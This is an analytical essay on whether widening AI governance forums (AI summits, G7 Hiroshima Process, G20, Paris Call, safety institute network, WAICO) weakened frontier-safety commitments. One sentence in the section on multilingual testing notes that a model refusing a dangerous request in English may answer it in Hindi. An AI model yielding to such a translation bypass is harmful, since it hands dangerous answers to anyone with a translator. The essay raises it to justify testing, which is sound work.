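A forum can have perfect compliance because its promises are shallow. Suppose a government gains *g* by breaking a promise but loses *L* if others notice, which happens with probability *p*. It keeps the promise as long as *g* is no larger than *p* × *L*. If *p* is 0.5 and *L* is 4, it keeps any promise when breaking it would gain 2 or less. A forum where breaking any promise gains 1 will therefore have perfect compliance. If the forum adopts a promise that gains members 3 to break, they will break it unless *L* rises to at least 6.

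A member that breaks a promise in an informal forum mostly loses reputation, and the other members cannot easily increase that loss. The argument therefore fits such forums well, and it makes the effect of enlargement harder to interpret. If new members insist on a weaker text, compliance may rise because members have promised less. A fall in compliance could mean that members had tried something more ambitious.

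Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whom they criticised, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most breaches of agreements come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, and the time it takes to change policy. If so, technical help and clearer rules would do more good than punishment. This seems right for a state that wants to test AI models but has nobody who can do it, and less convincing for a state that has the experts but wants its companies to stay ahead.

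Promises may also change the behaviour of states that were already unusually willing to keep them. Governments can choose to accept an IMF rule against restricting payments for ordinary foreign trade. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that those that accepted it imposed fewer restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that much of the difference arose because the governments most likely to comply were also the most likely to accept. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, compared governments that had been similar before some accepted the rule, and still found an effect.

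This exchange supports a moderate version of the 1996 critique. Part of what looks like obedience is selection, but probably not all of it. However, the rule is a precise legal obligation, while a promise to hold discussions on AI is vague and not legally binding. The critique is stronger for such promises, since it is hard to name anything a government did only because of the text.

### Can membership itself change a government?

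A forum might also influence members who have made no particular promise, because officials who meet regularly may copy one another. Most research on this used a dataset that includes only organisations founded by treaty. Roger and Rowan (2021), in *Analyzing international organizations*, collected membership data on 260 informal organisations and reran three well-known studies to see whether their results held. The studies concerned human rights, the links between democratisation and membership, and why states take part in global governance.

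The human rights study, by Brian Greenhill, is the most relevant. For each state, he averaged the human rights records of the members of each organisation it belonged to, then averaged those figures across the organisations. States whose fellow members had better records tended to improve their own. Roger and Rowan found the same pattern in informal organisations, where the effect appeared larger than in formal ones. An earlier draft, Roger and Rowan (2020), suggests that private meetings with less diplomatic ceremony may make persuasion easier.

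The other studies' findings did not all hold up as well. Adding informal bodies changed the estimated importance of domestic and international reasons for taking part in global governance. Across the three studies, the new data variously extended, qualified or contradicted the original results. A finding about treaty organisations may therefore not apply to the G7 or the AI summits.

Researchers disagree even about how large informal bodies are. Unlike Vabulas and Snidal, Roger and Rowan (2022) found in *The New Terrain of Global Governance* that these bodies are similar in size to treaty organisations.

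None of the three reruns tested whether governments kept summit promises, and states may choose organisations whose members they already resemble. If something like Greenhill's effect existed for AI safety, enlargement could improve the newcomer's practices but weaken those of older members. Suppose seven members whose safety practices each score 8 out of 10 admit a state that scores 2. The newcomer gets seven good examples to learn from, but the forum's average falls from 8 to 7.25, so the older members have slightly worse examples around them.

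### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

The closest thing to a compliance test for frontier models involves promises by companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

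In the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, listed twelve companies that had published frameworks. All twelve had made the Seoul commitments. The table sorts the twenty signatories by home country.

| Home country | On METR's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
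| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the 13 companies from G7 countries were on the list, but only two of the seven from elsewhere. The gap is large, but the sample is small and home country may not be the cause. Several of the absent companies were well behind the frontier and may have seen little reason to write a framework for severe risks. Publication is also an easy test to pass, since xAI met the deadline with a draft and then took about six months to produce the revised version it had promised within three.

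The safety frameworks that companies have published look weaker in content than their number suggests. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

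These criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But the missing pause thresholds are close to the core of what the companies promised. Sixty per cent of signatories complied by publishing a framework, but no framework scored above 35 per cent on content. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described this difference between compliance and depth.

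Unclear wording also makes it hard to settle accusations. Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google said it was honouring them. The commitments call for public transparency and for companies to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk, but they set no deadline for reporting on each new model and name no body to settle disputes.

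## What happened as AI forums took in more countries?

The number of countries endorsing the summit text rose from 28 at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to 87 at the fourth, at New Delhi in 2026. Over the same period, the promises about frontier models became vaguer. The increase in countries did not necessarily cause this, because the hosts, American policy and the economic stakes of AI also changed. The G7's interest in safety also fell and then recovered in those years, even though its membership did not grow.

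### Four summits compared

The table includes promises by companies where these were more specific than what governments agreed.

| Summit | Who took part | Who endorsed the governments' text | Notable absences from the text | Most specific commitment on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All of them | None | A smaller group, without China, agreed that governments should help test models before release |
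| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers from a wider group | 27 countries and the EU, at ministerial level | China | Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below set thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 100 countries | 61 signatories | United States, United Kingdom | Nothing new |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 countries | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Argentina, South Africa, Turkey | Companies promised to evaluate models in more languages |

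At Bletchley, the first summit, governments as different as those of China and the United States agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together, but not to hold back any model. A smaller group made more practical and detailed commitments, on testing by governments, in a session that China did not join.

The Seoul summit went furthest. Ministers agreed to work on defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. China took part but did not endorse the ministers' statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' commitments.

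Attendance jumped in Paris. The summit's statement had 61 signatories, including China, France, Germany and India, according to a Lithuanian news report, tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. They praised the earlier summits and noted the commitments made there but added none. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

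The United States and Britain again backed the summit declaration at New Delhi. About 118 countries took part, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration came out a day later than expected, with American and Chinese endorsement. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) put the endorsers at that point at 86 countries and two international organisations, and reported that the text contained no concrete commitments. A later list, in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), includes 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. Costa Rica and Guatemala have since joined.

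The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "frontier", "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led security measures. They also welcomed a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use.

Companies made two promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists seven North American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and four Indian developers. The first promise is to help produce evidence about AI's effect on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns how well models work across languages and cultures.

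### Did wider participation weaken the safety agenda?

The table provides the simplest argument that admitting more countries weakened the commitments. The most demanding promises came from Seoul, where slightly fewer countries endorsed the text than at Bletchley, and the weakest government text came from New Delhi. A declaration also has to be very mild for the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel to all endorse it.

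But most of the governments that could have insisted on a stronger text had been there from the start. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi one. These governments endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm in 2023 and did not repeat it in 2026. Few of the 61 newcomers have a company near the frontier, so they had little to lose from a sentence about the dangers of other countries' models. They may, however, have cared more about gaining access to AI than about losing control of it, and a host that wanted more than eighty endorsements had reason to write with them in mind.

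The drafting history gives some support to this last possibility. On 10 February, more than a week before the summit, EU governments received a revised draft, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), that was nearly identical to the final text. The declaration's late appearance therefore had little to do with last-minute concessions on its wording. India either wrote a mild text to begin with or softened it in earlier rounds.

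The host's priorities probably explain much of the change in the summits' focus, because the summits have no members and the host largely decides what they are about. Britain built its summit around the dangers of frontier models and put "safety" in the title. France held an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit", with seven themes that included skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), from the consultancy DGA Group, notes that safety was not a core theme in New Delhi, unlike at Bletchley, and that Indian officials wanted a broader idea of AI governance. The host's influence is hard to separate from the effect of including more countries, because India could set the agenda only once the summits let an emerging AI power host.

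American policy changed too. The Biden administration endorsed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul, but Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. A host that wanted American endorsement in 2026 had to avoid anything resembling regulation, whether it invited ten countries or 118.

Competition is the third rival explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from outside the summits. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the governance of frontier models was mostly absent from the G7's Kananaskis summit, two years after the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code. Leaders instead issued a statement about AI and prosperity, whose main projects were to speed up the adoption of AI by governments and small firms. Shamir and Khullar connect this to a general turn towards innovation, sovereignty and technological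 competition. In the same year, the EU withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI, and the British and American safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names.

The G7 is close to a control group because it had the same members in 2023 and 2025, so adding countries cannot explain why it lost interest in frontier safety. Its interest returned in 2026, with the same members and the same American president as the year before. Alarm about what new models could do in cyberattacks is a more likely cause than any change in who took part.

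Admitting more countries was therefore probably not the main reason the summit texts became weaker. It is harder to say whether a wide forum recovers as easily as a narrow one. Governments had less reason for alarm at the New Delhi summit than at the Evian summit four months later, so a fair comparison has to wait for the next AI summit.

The wider meetings also broadened the idea of safety to include how models behave in different languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' promise to evaluate their models in many languages as the first of its kind, though not binding, and credits years of research and advocacy for it. Such testing matters outside India too, because if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hindi, anyone with a translation program can get the answer. Still, the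 promise is much less demanding than the one made in Seoul to withhold a dangerous model.

### The G7 shared its code and kept its safety talks

The G7 and the EU launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. They wrote the code of conduct alone, finished it that October, and then looked for endorsers. Japan launched the Friends Group a year after the process began. By August 2026, 69 countries and the EU belonged to it, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026). A parallel "Partners' Community" had 52 companies and other organisations by October.

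The G7 also created a reporting framework to show whether developers follow the code. It began operating in February 2025. Developers describe in their own words how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Nineteen organisations answered in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 had answered a revised version by October 2026. Seven were Japanese both times, so all the growth came from outside Japan. The answers let outsiders compare companies, but answering is voluntary.

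Another report suggests much faster growth. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, citing Le Monde, reports that 56 new companies, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon, joined the Hiroshima Process when digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026. Some companies may have joined without reporting yet, or the two figures may measure different things. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had already agreed to report under the first version, so not all 56 were taking part for the first time. 春夏冬 points out that a larger Friends Group does not by itself lead more companies to report. A government can join it without having a developer, or without asking its developers to do anything.

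The "trusted partners" scheme that leaders discussed at Evian in June 2026 would offer something more valuable, access to the most advanced American models. The Straits Times reported that partners could use them to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that the US and the EU would both gain if the EU used the best models, because their financial systems are connected.

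Access to the restricted models could attract applicants who see little point in endorsing a text, and the G7 could ask for safety commitments in return. But the United States could decide alone whom to trust, because it issued the order restricting the models. It could also make the same offer to a Gulf state or India without involving the other six members.

By the autumn, G7 governments were talking about how to coordinate on safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had discussed setting up an organisation for AI safety with his counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the French chair's statement proposed something smaller. 春夏冬 describes its main points:

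- Frontier models bring two kinds of risk. One comes from cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the other from people who misuse models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
- Developers can take measures at every stage, including before they release a model.
- G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding risks and incidents and to sharing information about them.
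- They should use existing work where they can, including that of the safety institutes' network, the standards organisations, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework.

The statement also mentions a dedicated high-level group, an option that ministers considered but did not adopt. It would have connected four existing G7 groups, which deal separately with digital policy, cybersecurity, financial regulators' cyber work and cyber diplomacy. If a new model could break into banks, for example, all four might have to act within days, though each answers to different ministries. Ministers did agree to consider common methods of assessing risk, according to Jiji Press, which links the meeting to a sharp rise in break-ins to Japanese companies' computers.

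Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea attended the meeting as guests but took part only in the discussion of protecting children online. The G7 and the OECD discussed frontier AI without them. Yet South Korea had hosted the summit that produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and both it and Kenya belong to the institutes' network. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to use the Friends Group to share the G7's values with the world. So far, emerging AI powers have mostly received the Hiroshima Process's rules and had little part in writing them.

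### The G20 under an American host

The G20 already includes China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, so an agreement there on testing or incident reporting would cover much more of the world's AI than a G7 agreement would. The United States, the G20 host in 2026, did not want such an agreement. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan notes that this would remove the places where governments could write rules, which is different from proposing weaker ones. Canada indicated it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

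Ministers agreed on a statement the next day. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the statement's six subjects: policies that favour innovation, technology for prosperity, technical skills, intellectual property, standards, and investment in supply chains. The risk from frontier models is not among them, though the work on standards could touch on it. Ministers also adopted the "Carolina Principles", which call on countries to invest in basic research, help turn it into products, and make trusted technology easier to adopt.

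Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity". It was easy to reach, since most of these governments already pay for research and want their companies to sell the results. The consensus presumably did not include South Africa, which the United States had barred from meetings during the US presidency.

In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The board is an international body that the G20 set up after a crisis, so the warning fitted badly with the American request.

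Britain plans a different approach when it takes over the presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions in 2027 and to promote international standards and medical uses of AI, according to Libnanews (2026). This will test the argument about hosts. If nearly the same twenty-one members take up frontier safety under a British chair, the host mattered more in 2026 than the forum's size did. If they do not, the result will be harder to interpret, because the United States could still block a text.

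### What did the Paris Call's signatories promise?

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) says the meeting continued the talks at Evian. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which both governments and companies signed.

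Official sources disagree about which governments signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. These three may have signed after Canada published its list, which was still open to additions. But Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted only six countries that evening.

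The company lists match more closely. Both include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, and the Canadian list adds Sakana AI. The Canadian list also includes four civil-society groups, one of which is LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

Published copies of the declaration differ slightly in wording. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy both include verification among the areas where signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. Informal declarations usually lack the official keeper who would settle such differences in a treaty.

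The signatories made these main promises:

- **Everyone:** to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format, and put them in a public repository. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.
- **Developers:** to disclose what their models can do, their limits and their known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use.
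- **Governments:** to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation.

The promise about shutdown is fairly specific, and it covers unreleased models. Other promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company may be able to carry on as it does now. Signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information quickly, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. They also acknowledged the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards, which is easiest with open-weight models, but made no firm promise about it.

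Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticizes the Paris Call as too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The criticism is fair, although the Seoul commitments had no enforcement either. The Paris text is weaker than Seoul's in one respect, because it does not commit companies to set risk thresholds and to stop if they cannot stay below them.

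Its reliance on national authorities may be a larger weakness. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI answer mainly to American regulators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. The promise to comply with a national authority's standards adds nothing where that authority has set none. In the EU, the promise could support developers' existing legal duties.

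According to ABC Color, the French presidency presents the declaration as the first to gather company commitments to an international response to the risks of advanced models. That is true only in a narrow sense, because twenty companies had already made promises at Seoul, though in a separate text from the governments'. Only five of those twenty (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) signed in Paris. Google and Meta, which joined the company commitments at both Seoul and New Delhi, did not.

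Anyone can still sign the Paris Call without passing an entry test or a vote, but it has no plan for regular meetings where new signatories could take part in decisions. So far it has attracted few of the states that enlargement is meant to include. China, India, Brazil, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE appear on neither list of governments. All ten companies come from G7 countries, whereas seven of the twenty at Seoul came from elsewhere. The Paris Call covers less of the world's AI industry than an agreement reached two and a half years earlier.

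### The safety institutes kept ten members and widened their tests

The network of safety institutes also grew out of the Seoul summit, where leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to encourage cooperation between such bodies. When the network started in November 2024, Kenya had joined, while Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. AISI listed the same ten members in 2026, so the network has admitted nobody since its launch.

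The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has changed its name more than its membership. The new name, adopted in December 2025, refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety. The UK government attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A more neutral name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, though neither government has given that as a reason.

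The network still works on questions that matter for safety, despite its new name. Its members have run three joint exercises, and more members took part in the later ones.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2024 | One model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
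| Published February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined |
| Published July 2025 | AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led; other members joined |

The first exercise focused more on how to test models than on how dangerous they were. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how experts from the three institutes met weekly, ran the tests on two software platforms, and recorded each choice they made, such as how random and how long the model's answers could be. Choices like these can change a model's score, so two governments that test the same model differently may disagree about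 how capable it is, which would also be a problem for a treaty or code that depends on test results.

The second exercise added languages that the founding testers might have missed, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The United States is not among the participants it lists. The third exercise, described in the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), came closer to testing the risks that worry governments most, because an agent that can commit fraud or break into a computer doesn't need a human to carry out each step.

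Adding participants did not make the work shallower in this case. The number of testers grew from three to at least nine while the institutes moved on to harder questions. That fits the expectation that technical standards can support many members. But the institutes already belonged to the network and had staff who could do the work, so the exercises are weak evidence about what would happen if countries without such staff joined.

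Other governments increasingly rely on the work of the network's ten members. The G7 chair's statement in October recommended using it, and the Paris Call's signatories want the network to make its methods more accessible to countries in other regions. The network invited companies and civil-society groups to its 2026 meeting in Seoul, but China, India, Brazil and the Gulf states are still not members.

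## What do emerging AI powers want, and where else can they go?

At the Evian summit in June 2026, Prime Minister Modi said democratic countries should have access to advanced AI models that can protect critical infrastructure and help them respond to cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *Prime Minister Modi promotes human-centred AI governance at G7*. Later, at the first summit of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had founded in July, Iranian officials asked for affordable access to models and computing power for all countries, as Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports.

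Both governments want access, but India proposed admitting countries based on their values. India expected to qualify, while Modi's wording would exclude Iran, China and the Gulf monarchies.

### Five countries and what they ask for

India has many engineers and a very large market, but no company at the frontier. Its cabinet approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme in March 2024, much of it for computing power. In early 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called India the company's second-largest market. Modi wanted rules as well as technology, and at Evian he asked for common standards and for systems that are safe by design.

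India has also tried to enlarge a forum from within. In 2024, while chairing the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), it proposed expanding membership from 29 to about 44, and later to 65, partly to bring in more developing countries. The United States, France, South Korea and Brazil were among those that agreed, according to Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024). GPAI reached 44 countries that July, but it did so by merging with the OECD's AI work. Most of the newcomers were European, so India did not get much of the change in membership it wanted.

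Brazil's main asset is a market of more than 210 million people. In 2024, its government announced an AI plan worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion), and that December its Senate passed a bill to regulate AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the bill as requiring a risk assessment before a system goes on the market, with penalties for violations. Such a law would give Brazil some power over foreign developers that want Brazilian customers, whether or not Brazil belongs to the G7.

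In international forums, Brazil has asked mainly for equality between states. It chaired BRICS in 2025 and hosted the summit that produced the group's statement on AI. The statement puts the UN at the centre of governance and defends each country's right to regulate. Brazil belongs to GPAI, adheres to the OECD principles, and signed the founding treaty of WAICO.

The UAE has capital and energy, and it wants chips. Its Technology Innovation Institute publishes the open-weight Falcon models, and MGX, a state-backed investment company, owns a stake in OpenAI. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The project depends on export licences from Washington because the most advanced chips are American designs. The United States has since relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with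 Iran, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UAE obtained that concession from one government without needing any forum's approval.

South Korea probably has the strongest industrial position of the five. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, and companies such as Naver and LG train their own models. Its general AI law took effect in January 2026. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit, belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and aims to become one of the world's top three AI countries. It is not a member of the G7, so it had no part in the digital ministers' talks on frontier AI in October 2026.

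Kenya has much less money and computing power, though Okolo and Raji name Nairobi among the cities where AI talent is gathering. Its national strategy of March 2025 focuses on infrastructure, data and research, which it would need to build its own systems. A bill proposed in 2023 would set up a professional society for robotics and AI and require licences, but its critics think it is too narrow and hard to enforce. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a plan for a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. Kenya therefore depends on outsiders for capital and chips. Even so, unlike India and Brazil, it belongs to the institutes' network, and it is a founding member of WAICO.

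### Attending a meeting and shaping its text

These memberships are weak evidence of influence. Okolo and Raji look at who took part in AI conventions, standards and summits, focusing on what they call the Global Majority, meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They object that governments from these countries often attend with only a minor role or sign agreements others have already drafted, and they want these governments to help write the texts from the start.

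Their examples show that attending negotiations, drafting a text and signing it are only loosely connected. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhered to the OECD principles despite having no vote in the OECD. Judging influence by signatures would therefore credit Brazil with influence in the OECD and Mexico with none in the Council of Europe, when the opposite may be true.

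Regional bodies give these governments more control over the wording. In April 2025, a summit in Rwanda drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost 100 countries and produced an African declaration on AI, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. The declaration came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund. African governments could write what they wanted, but no frontier AI company is headquartered in Africa, so they were mostly writing about technology that others control.

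Okolo and Raji attribute weak participation partly to a lack of resources. They report that about 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide, and that the United States has almost half the world's data centres. Among other remedies, they recommend paying for officials to travel, training policy specialists, rotating the leadership of forums and measuring inclusion regularly. These measures would help Kenya far more than the UAE, which can easily pay for a delegation. "Global Majority" is also a very broad category, covering both Tuvalu and China, which holds 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patents by the figures they cite.

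The study doesn't establish how much any country changed a text. That would require comparing successive drafts and tracing each change to the government that asked for it, but many drafts never become public. India plausibly influenced the companies' promise at New Delhi to test models in more languages, but it had that influence as the host and loses it when the next summit begins.

### One vote each in Shanghai

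WAICO gives its members a vote without requiring them to be invited to host anything first. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), no country had formally announced membership before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed the organisation. Twenty-nine countries, including China, then signed the founding treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

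Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa were among the original signatories. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the number of founding states at 38.

Any state can join WAICO, and its decision-making council can give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European standards project in China. Bangladesh has chosen to be an observer. Singapore was still considering its invitation when Anna Sytnik wrote *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column on the treaty for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

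According to Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, each WAICO member has one vote, and WAICO's council can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. If all 38 founders voted, 26 votes would be enough to pass a decision and 13 would be enough to block it. China therefore has no formal veto, and Brazil, which can block a text in BRICS or the G20, can't do so alone in WAICO. The treaty also provides for a secretariat, so WAICO started with the central staff and the way around vetoes that Koremenos and her colleagues expect a large organisation to need.

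Sytnik doubts that equal votes give members equal influence over how decisions are prepared. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the treaty and its records. Members must consider regional balance when they choose a chair, but the treaty sets no fixed rotation. The treaty creates no permanent independent body for scientific advice, although WAICO intends to help harmonise technical standards. Besides annual contributions, WAICO can accept donations from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. The treaty requires no public register of donations and sets no limit on one donor's share, so a single government could pay for most of the work.

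WAICO's powers are modest. It deals only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, not compulsory arbitration. SESEC lists three priorities for it: training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. None of these involves inspecting a developer or stopping the release of a model. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. That is plausible, because officials and engineers who learn on Chinese systems may adopt the standards that come with them.

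The organisation is also very new. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying information from China's foreign ministry, reports that China's legislature had ratified the treaty by November. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reports that Russia's government accepted it the same month. Klerk, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. Many other founders had not finished ratifying when Sytnik wrote.

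### Pax Silica and the American offer

The United States has organised its partners more loosely through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The declaration they signed is not binding. Its stated aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", which VOA explains as reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country. India and the UAE joined later. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, and to joint research, according to IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides*.

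In November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains rely on. They also called for coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", a phrase Western governments normally use about China. Anews reports that they agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

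The declaration concerns the supply of technology much more than the behaviour of models. VOA describes its two main subjects as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, neither of which covers testing models before release. If India or the UAE can get chips and investment by cooperating on supply chains, they have less reason to accept safety conditions from the G7. For these two countries, the strongest alternative to a G7 seat probably comes from Washington rather than Shanghai.

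### How an alternative changes the price of admission

In economics, a party's outside option is the best result it can get without a deal. For a state that wants to join a forum, this could be a rival organisation, a bilateral agreement or its own technology. The better the state's outside option, the less the forum can usually ask of it.

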